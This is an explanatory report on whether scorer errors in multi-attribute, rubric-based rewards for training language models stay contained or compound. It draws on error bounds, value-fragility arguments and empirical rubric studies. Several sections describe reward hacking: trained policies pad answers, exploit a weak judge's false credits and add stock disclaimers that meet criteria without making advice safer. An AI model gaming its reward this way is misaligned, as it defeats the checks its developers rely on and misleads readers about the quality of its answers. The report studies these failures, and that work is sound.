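# Do errors in multi-attribute reward models compound or stay contained?

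## What is a multi-attribute reward, and when does an error in it count as contained?

A multi-attribute reward is a number that developers use to train an AI system. They get it by scoring the system's output on several qualities and combining the scores. Training makes outputs with a high reward more likely and those with a low reward less likely. Each scored quality, such as correctness or brevity, is a dimension of the reward. Each dimension has a scorer, which can be a program, a trained model, or a language model acting as judge. All scorers make mistakes. Because the scores are combined into one number, a mistake in scoring brevity can in principle change how correct the trained system's answers are.

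### Training on a reward

A language model generates output by sampling one fragment of text after another, so the same prompt can yield many different outputs, each with its own probability. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a rule for turning prompts into outputs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as a loop in which the policy generates outputs, the scorers assign them rewards, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected reward, and the changed policy generates the next batch. Each update therefore changes the kind of output the scorers receive next.

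A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one. Most tasks have no such check, so developers often use a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would judge an output to be. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two outputs, A and B, and developers fit a score $r$ so that the probability of preferring A is $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Developers then train the model that produces the outputs to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because without the penalty it may end up exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

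Training optimises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward the designers want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward error as any case where the two disagree about an output. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

### From several scores to one number

The usual argument for splitting the reward is that a single overall mark does not show which aspect of an answer was weak. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic judgments, which give one mark, from analytic ones, which score each dimension separately, and atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The last two are forms of rubric, a list of written criteria. In training, developers often write a new rubric for each prompt. The instructions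 for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, with a weight on each, and classify conciseness as optional.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple multi-attribute reward used in a large training run. DeepSeek first summed an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them. It later added a score for the share of words in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. This score slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it to make the output more readable. A fall in one dimension is therefore not always an error, since designers sometimes accept it to improve another.

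The commonest formula for combining $K$ scores is the weighted sum

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K,$$

where $r_k$ is the score on dimension $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the rubric version, with a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion and a division by the total weight, so that the reward lies between 0 and 1. Other aggregation rules exist, such as taking the lowest score, but the sum is the natural place to start.

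Take an answer scored from 0 to 10 on correctness (weight 0.6), clarity (0.2) and brevity (0.2). The policy produces three answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 3 | 7.0 | +1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5.0 | −1 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each output with the others sampled for the same prompt:

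$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the total reward of output $i$ and $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. The advantages are calculated from the three rewards' mean of 6 and standard deviation of 1 (dividing by $G-1$). Training makes A more likely and C less likely.

Each answer gets a single advantage, so training that discourages C's mistakes also discourages its brevity, even though C was the briefest of the three. Summing the rewards also discards information about how much an answer achieved. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the smallest case, two outputs with two yes-or-no rewards each. If one output earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.7071 whether it satisfied one reward or both.

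### Four ways for one dimension to go wrong

A reward can omit a dimension. If the designers forget brevity, its weight is effectively zero, and training limits answer length only through any link between brevity and the other two scores.

An attribute's weight can be wrong. Swapping the weights of correctness and brevity in the example changes the rewards of A, B and C to 4.6, 5.6 and 7.4. The attribute scores are all still accurate, but training pushes the model towards C, the answer with the most mistakes.

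The scorer can be biased, meaning that it errs in a consistent direction. A bias that is the same for every output does no harm under GRPO, since adding 2 to every brevity score raises the group mean by as much as it raises each reward. But a bias can distort the advantages if it varies between outputs. Suppose the clarity scorer overrates headings and gives B, which has several, a 10 instead of the 7 it deserves. B's reward rises to 6.6 and its advantage rises from 0 to 0.38. A's advantage falls from 1 to 0.76, even though all its scores were correct, because advantages are calculated relative to the group.

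The scorer can also be noisy, with random errors in both directions. Much of the noise averages out over many updates. It averages out less well when someone picks the best-scoring output from a large batch, because the winner is likely to be one whose score the noise raised.

Errors by language models acting as judges are often closer to consistent bias than to random noise. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several such judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical criteria, the weakest judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 1.0%, an imbalance that random errors would be unlikely to produce.

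Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used an earlier, different classification in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic control, blood glucose control and a video game, and sorted the faults into misweighting, wrong ontology (measuring something else instead of the intended thing) and wrong scope (measuring the right thing in only some places). Their epidemic reward that ignored political cost is a wrong ontology in their scheme and a missing dimension in the one above. Their traffic reward that used average speed instead of commute time is closer to a biased scorer. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

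### Contained, spreading and compounding errors

An error is contained if its harm stays in its own dimension and is roughly in proportion to the error's size and weight. Suppose the brevity scorer overlooks text inside lists, and the policy learns to pad its lists. The true scores might then run as follows:

| True score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 6 | 7 |
| Clarity | 6 | 7 |
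| Brevity | 6 | 4 |
| Overall | 6.0 | 6.4 |

If brevity had stayed at 6, the overall score would have been 6.8. The error lowered the score by 0.4, which is the two-point drop in brevity times brevity's weight of 0.2.

A spreading error lowers true quality on other dimensions. Let the brevity scorer count words and nothing else, so that an answer with its reasoning cut out gets full marks:

| True score | Before training | After training |
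|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 6 | 4 |
| Clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Brevity | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The dimension with the faulty scorer is the only one that improved. Someone who audited brevity alone would find nothing wrong.

A compounding error does harm that grows with optimisation pressure, which is how far training or selection pushes the policy towards a high proxy reward. The clarity scorer that likes headings could produce this pattern:

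| True score | Before training | Step 200 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Clarity | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Brevity | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Overall | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Proxy reward | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

A few headings help the reader, but they stop helping when they fill the page. All the harm in this table is to clarity, so an error can compound without spreading to other attributes. Errors also compound when together they lower the overall score by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, two faults that would each lower the score by 0.4 alone might lower it by 1.5 together.

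A model trained on a faulty reward should be compared with one trained on a sound reward, since a sound reward may also give up some brevity to gain correctness. Few experiments include this second training run. Most compare the trained model with the model before training or with an earlier stage of the same run.

Both kinds of uncontained error occur in rubric training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a fairly accurate judge and rubrics that mostly rewarded the presence of content. Completeness rose, but factual correctness, conciseness and relevance fell, and judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model. They describe the link between the rubric's emphasis and these losses as a correlation. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy score and a "gold" score, used as a stand-in for true quality, both rose until about step 240. The gold score peaked there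 at 31.2% and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### The simplest guarantee

One containment result needs only a line of algebra. Write $R$ for the true reward and $\hat R$ for the proxy, and suppose they differ by at most $e$ on every possible output. Let $y^*$ be the output with the highest true reward and $\hat y$ the one with the highest proxy reward. Then

$$R(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat R(\hat y) - e \;\ge\; \hat R(y^*) - e \;\ge\; R(y^*) - 2e.$$

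The first and last steps use the limit on the error, once for each output. The middle step holds because no output has a higher proxy reward than $\hat y$. So the true reward of $\hat y$ is at most $2e$ below the highest true reward of any output, no matter how extensive the search for $\hat y$ is.

If the total reward is a weighted sum with correct weights, a scorer that is off by at most $e_k$ on dimension $k$ changes the total by at most $w_k e_k$, and errors in several dimensions add rather than multiply. For example, a clarity judge with weight 0.2 that is off by up to 2 points changes the total by at most $e = 0.4$, so the worst-case loss is $2e = 0.8$. If scores must stay between 0 and 10, even a useless clarity scorer has $e$ of at most 2, which limits the loss to 4 points. Learned reward models usually produce unbounded scores, so this last limit doesn't apply to them.

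*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a more general form, for any two policies and for tasks of $H$ steps with a reward at each. The true gain from moving to a new policy is at least the proxy gain minus $2H$ times the largest error $e$. If an answer is scored once, as a whole, then $H = 1$ and the subtracted term is $2e$, as before. For a task with fifty scored steps, it is $100e$.

The bound covers only half of what "contained" means, though, because it limits the overall loss but not which attributes it affects. Suppose the true best answer is A from the example, which scores 9, 5 and 3 for a total of 7.0, and a rival scores 7, 7 and 3 for a total of 6.2. If the clarity judge rates A two points too low and the rival two points too high, both get a proxy reward of 6.6. If the tie goes to the rival, the loss is 0.8, the most the bound allows. The loss comes entirely from correctness, which falls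 from 9 to 7, while clarity rises from 5 to 7.

### Ordinary outputs and unusual ones

The premise covers every possible output, but developers check a scorer only on outputs that some existing model tends to write, and they report an average. Training then searches for the highest-scoring outputs, which favours those the scorer overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about proxies in general. It says that a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but that superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score on outputs unlike those used to build the proxy.

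Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weaker judge with a stronger one. On answers from the model they were about to train, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three reference models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. They then used each judge in training and, every 25 steps, checked the criteria that it had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. A better judge can evidently keep the error from growing over a run of that length, but a fair number of the new credits were still wrong.

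Average accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, even with accuracy measures they designed to ignore harmless mistakes.

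The $2e$ bound is too pessimistic in some cases, because some errors are harmless. If the policy almost never produces an output, a wrong score for it has almost no influence. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of policies, but only when the output's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Other errors help. A mediocre answer that the policy produces often can hold up training for a long time, and scoring it too low helps the policy move past it.

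*Correlated Proxies* (2024) replaces the demand for accuracy everywhere with one that developers can come closer to checking: that proxy and true reward correlate, with coefficient $r$, on the outputs of the starting policy. The guaranteed true gain, in standard deviations, is then

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of half a standard deviation. At $\chi^2 = 4$ the same proxy gain guarantees no improvement at all.

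## What happens when one dimension is left out?

When a reward omits one dimension, the damage could be limited to that dimension, or it could spoil answers that are otherwise good. Writers on AI risk argued about a more general version of this question long before developers trained language models on rubrics. They asked what a powerful AI system would do if it were given an almost complete list of human values.

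### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that losing a single component of human value can make the future worthless. He reasoned that valuable things exist because some agent values them and acts to bring them about, so if the agents that shape the future don't value something, nothing else will reliably produce it.

Yudkowsky then argues that an agent with a value missing would not recover it by being intelligent. He uses boredom as an example. An agent that maximises some goal benefits from trying new things only until it finds a good option. From then on it does best by repeating that option, so an intelligent agent need not dislike repetition. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and an agent without the quirk has no reason to acquire it.

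Finally, Yudkowsky argues that the worth of everything else can depend on one component of human value. An agent with all of human value except boredom might spend the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. An agent that values pleasant feelings, but not the events they are about, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. An agent that places no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

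*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, distinguishes the claim that values are fragile from the weaker claim that they are complex. Values are complex if no short set of rules can sum them up. They are fragile if losing a small part of the rules leads to results that most people would find unacceptable. Similarly, dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. Values could be complex without being fragile. Leaving one item off a long list might lose only what that item contributed, in which case the error would stay contained.

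Katja Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, doubted that the examples prove much. A person describing a face from scratch might forget nostrils, but a model trained on photographs produces faces that have them, even if the faces are imperfect in other ways. Forgetting to mention consciousness looks like the same kind of mistake, and an AI system that learned about human flourishing from many examples might not make it. Grace also objected that the examples all remove a component entirely, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a component is present but slightly wrong.

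Grace also objects that the argument assumes an AI system that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually, people can keep modifying it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Corporations and political processes already have aims that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure repeatedly correct them. Grace considers the speed of correction an empirical question and had seen little analysis of it.

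The comparison with faces is weaker than it looks, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas training on a reward searches for the outputs with the highest scores, including those that score well by mistake. One commenter on Grace's essay objected that any maximiser would find "bugs" in its learned model of morality and exploit them. This objection doesn't refute the point about total omissions, because how bad it is for a dimension to be low or absent can still differ between dimensions.

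Language models have since made the first doubt more pressing, because they answer moral questions much as people do. A participant in the forum discussion *Fragility of value vs LLMs* argues that this makes the pure form of the thesis look "a little absurd". The reply there is that understanding a value is different from having it, which seems right for a model trained on a reward. The model may know that readers like short answers, but training will not favour short answers if the reward omits brevity.

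In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals can be disastrous in systems that optimise for them extremely hard. Instead of such systems, he recommends building ones that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, since these can behave safely even with somewhat wrong motives. On this view, whether leaving out a dimension is disastrous depends as much on how hard the system optimises as on which dimensions are included.

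### Ten units and three dimensions

A small example shows how Yudkowsky and Grace could each be right about different dimensions. Suppose an answer has ten units of space to divide among three dimensions, and each extra unit spent on a dimension helps less than the one before. If the proxy reward counts only two of the dimensions, the policy maximizes this reward by giving those two five units each and the third none.

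If the true value of each dimension is the square root of its units, an equal split is worth 5.48 and the policy's split is worth 4.47, a loss of 18%. If the true value is the natural logarithm of the units, the equal split is worth 3.61 and the policy's split is worth minus infinity. The table gives the totals for splits that leave something for the omitted dimension and divide the rest equally among the other dimensions.

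| Units for the omitted dimension | Total with square roots | Total with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 5.48 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 5.24 | 3.01 |
| 0.1 | 4.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.57 | −1.39 |
| 0 | 4.47 | −∞ |

The best split is the same in both columns, but the penalty for leaving a dimension at zero differs. With square roots, the omitted dimension contributes nothing and the other two keep their value, just as a face without nostrils is still mostly a face. With logarithms, zero on one dimension cancels any amount of the others, as Yudkowsky claims would happen if consciousness were left out.

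Adding more dimensions reduces the square-root loss but doesn't prevent the infinite logarithmic loss. If the ten units were spread across ten dimensions and the proxy omitted one, the square-root loss would shrink to 5%, but the logarithmic loss would still be infinite. In the original example, reserving just one unit for the missing dimension recovers about three-quarters of the square-root loss and nearly all of the logarithmic loss.

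### When does an omission guarantee harm?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves when this kind of loss is unbounded. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, which correspond to the dimensions in this report. The true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A resource limit allows only states with $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value $b_i$. The designer writes a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. An AI agent then changes the state gradually, stays within the resource limit, and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent works.

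Their first theorem is that if the state converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum value. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

The main theorem concerns the set of states that are both possible and reasonably good:

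$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}.$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below $u$. Then for any level of utility, however low, and any proxy with a missing attribute, optimisation eventually pushes utility to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so the guarantee fails without compactness.

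Because $C$ rises with every attribute, all the attributes compete for the same resources. If they didn't compete, the agent could maximise the proxy without changing the omitted attributes.

Compactness rules out cases where units can be traded between dimensions without limit and without lowering the true value. Suppose the true value in the ten-unit example were just the total number of units. Moving a unit from the omitted dimension to another would then leave the true value unchanged. If units could also go below zero, a split of 505, 505 and −1,000 would be as good as an equal split, and the set of good states would be unbounded. The omission would ruin one dimension without changing the overall score.

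The low floor determines how far the harm can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. They prove that the set is compact if sensitivities never increase and tend to zero as attributes grow, $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of raising an attribute never falls below some positive amount. In the example, the sensitivity is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ for square roots and $1/x$ for logarithms, where $x$ is the number of units. Both shrink towards zero as $x$ grows. The difference is at the bottom, where a square root stops at zero and a logarithm falls without limit.

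The theorem's last assumption is that the agent optimises the proxy fully. Training runs usually stop earlier, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits optimisation further. The dimensions also may not compete in practice, because a better-organised answer can be both clearer and shorter. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which dimension will suffer than to how much it will suffer in a given run.

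Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The best ranking scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement gives 7.07 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy contains. A developer who checked the system during the early rise would conclude that the proxy worked.

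### Remedies in the model

The simplest remedy is to freeze the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent keeps them at their starting values, and the proxy matches true utility with those values held fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. If the ten-unit example starts at 2, 2, 2, with four units unspent, an agent that freezes the third dimension divides those units between the other two and reaches 4, 4, 2. The logarithmic total rises from 2.08 to 3.47, close to the best possible 3.61. This remedy is difficult to apply because the agent must preserve attributes its designer may never have thought of.

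Another remedy is to let people change the proxy as the state changes. This alone guarantees nothing, because an agent could badly damage an omitted attribute for a tiny proxy gain before anyone intervened. In that worst case, the designer's best option is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy gain requires.

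With an efficient agent, the designer should put the most sensitive dimensions in the proxy. For example, if the split is 5, 4, 1 and values are logarithmic, the sensitivities are 0.20, 0.25 and 1. A two-dimension proxy should contain the second and third, so that the agent takes units from the first, where they matter least. True utility is certain to rise for a while, but if the agent continues for too long, it will leave too little in the first dimension. The designer has to update the proxy before that happens, so the guarantee holds only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

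Combining the remedies leads to the best state. In each round, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else fixed. Starting from 5, 4, 1, the agent holds the 4 fixed and evens out the other two, which gives 3, 4, 3. Pairing the 4 with one of the 3s gives 3.5, 3.5, 3, and further rounds approach 3.33 for each. The proxy never contains more than two attributes, but whoever chooses the next pair has to know how sensitive all three are.

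### A rubric that mostly rewarded content

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other training settings the same.

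To evaluate the runs, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, giving credit only where all three agreed. A difference between the training judge's reward and the panel's reward points to mistakes by the judge. The panel also compared answers without the rubric. If it picks one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric is probably missing something.

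With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the problem began with mistakes in grading. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising until near the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote better answers by the panel's grading, but they exploited the judge's mistakes about as much as the smaller model did, judging by the similar rise in the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected.

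Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement with several parts. In 35% it credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific point. Crediting half of a two-part requirement has the same effect as deleting the other half from the rubric, so a weak judge can create small omissions in a complete rubric. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both models.

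The panel is an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising passes and recognising fails. The panel was clearly better than the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76 and 75 in the two subjects, but no better than the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 80 in both. Some of the strong judge's credits that the panel rejected (19–28% of new credits in science) may therefore have been correct.

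HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, showed the same difference between the judges. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. The run with the strong judge had gone well by every measure that used a rubric.

When the panel judged the answers without a rubric, the result reversed. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, and the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. It also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

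| Dimension | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics may explain why. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether statements were true or forbade something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. Few criteria penalized padding, so the model could raise its reward by adding material, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during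 training.

A dimension can have many criteria and still be badly measured, as safety was. Criteria for disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, carried 8.4% of the weight. The model went from satisfying 25.6% of them to 60.4%, the biggest improvement in any category, but the panel's rating of safety fell slightly. Adding a standard warning satisfied the criterion without making the advice safer.

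The fall in correctness seems to come mainly from longer answers. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria rewarding content tended to contain more factual claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. The panel rated answers by the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long would score lower even with the same error rate. The extra mistakes are still bad for a patient who reads them, but they aren't evidence that the model had become more likely to get each claim wrong.

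The judges had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may have enlarged the decline in overall quality ratings. However, all three independently rated overall quality lower after training.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the evidence for this explanation is only correlational. They did not train a second model on rubrics with more balanced weights, which would have tested whether the imbalance caused the losses. They also trained only once for each combination of subject and judge, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. As next steps, they suggest reweighting the categories, adding criteria that penalise specific faults, or updating rubrics during training.

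Using a better judge more than halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even in science, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time. Better grading can correct mistakes in judging a rubric's criteria, but it can't add missing criteria.

Some common checks would also miss the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, HealthBench scores rose by almost half, but overall quality fell by 0.24 when the panel rated answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards content, so the benchmark shares much of the training rubrics' bias. The decline was smaller than on the original prompts, more likely because the questions differ than because HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller decline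 consistent with that better balance, but the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated overall quality did not see them.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and indicated when to stop the runs with a weak judge. With the strong judge, however, the gap kept shrinking to the end, even as quality without the rubric fell. The signal only measures the model against the rubric's criteria, so it cannot detect problems those criteria don't cover.

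### Repairing a rubric before training

One way to find a missing criterion is to look for bad answers that get full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before training begins. Its method, RubricArmor, is meant for rubrics that a language model writes directly from a prompt, which often leave out requirements or state them too loosely. In one example, the rubric checks only the name of the capital of France, so an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

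RubricArmor alternates between attack and repair. A language model writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious fault. The attack succeeds if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. Another model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

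Yang and colleagues first tested whether the repaired rubrics could pick the better of two answers. The repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for ChasingTail, the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly grew (on JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

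Having the attacking model write a faulty answer was important, apparently because it finds many more gaps in the rubric by exploiting them than by imagining them. When it only described possible faults, accuracy fell to 71.7%, perhaps because some of the repairs penalised faults that no answer would have had. When it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but did not try to make them bad, accuracy was 72.8%.

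The repaired rubrics also improved training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across five measures. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RubricArmor raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 15.6% to 24.3%, while ChasingTail reached 22.8%. For the 7B version, ChasingTail had a slightly higher uncorrected win rate, 40.0% against 39.6%, but RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9% after the correction. Its lead therefore doesn't come from padding, which was the main fault in the medical runs.

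These are measures of overall preference, and Yang and colleagues do not report results for correctness, relevance or safety separately. Their results show that repairing rubrics improves answers overall, but not that it protects the dimensions a rubric had neglected. The method also depends on which faults the attacking model finds and the separate judge recognises. A policy in training generates far more answers than seven rounds of attack can cover, and it may find a gap that the attacks did not expose.

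## How much harm does a wrong weight do?

Leaving a dimension out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, but most weighting errors are milder. For example, designers may include clarity but give it twice or half the weight it deserves. Psychologists studied such errors decades before anyone trained a language model on a rubric, and they found that weights usually matter surprisingly little. However, they studied choices among existing options, whereas a policy in training generates its own options.

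### Predicting with the wrong weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how well a weighted sum predicts an outcome when nobody knows the best weights. For example, a university might add up an applicant's test scores, grades and the selectivity of their previous college to predict how its staff will later rate the student. Dawes called a model proper if its weights give the best prediction, and improper if they are set by intuition, made equal or chosen at random.

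Dawes and Corrigan compared these models on five data sets. They put all the variables on a common scale and made sure each one counted in the right direction. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each data set. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
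| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by staff | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average human judge every time. They also beat fitted weights on new cases in three of the four comparisons, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. Dawes said that fitting weights requires 15 or 20 cases per variable. Fitted weights did better on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 variables. In the ellipse experiment, the true value was a sum of products of size, shape and greyness, so no weighted sum could match it exactly, but equal weights came very close.

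### Flat maxima

Dawes explained these results by a "flat maximum": near the best weights, changing them hardly changes the result. The term comes from decision analysis. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, give the example of an observer who has to say which of two objects is brighter. Let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one nothing. The observer should choose the first object whenever the probability that it is brighter exceeds ½. If all probabilities come up equally often, an observer who uses some other cutoff $p$ earns on average

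$$\tfrac{3}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

A cutoff of ¼ is a large mistake, but the loss is only 1/16, or about 8% of the best possible earnings. The loss grows with the square of the mistake, so halving the mistake cuts the loss to a quarter.

Winterfeldt and Edwards remark that researchers had rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". The dismayed experimenters had used payments to get people to respond in exactly the right way, and found that people lost little money by responding differently. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) presents flatness as an advantage, because it lets people choose a simple, inexpensive model with little loss. Both views make sense for a reward. When the maximum is flat, designers' mistakes about weights do little harm, but the policy also has little incentive to get a trade-off exactly right.

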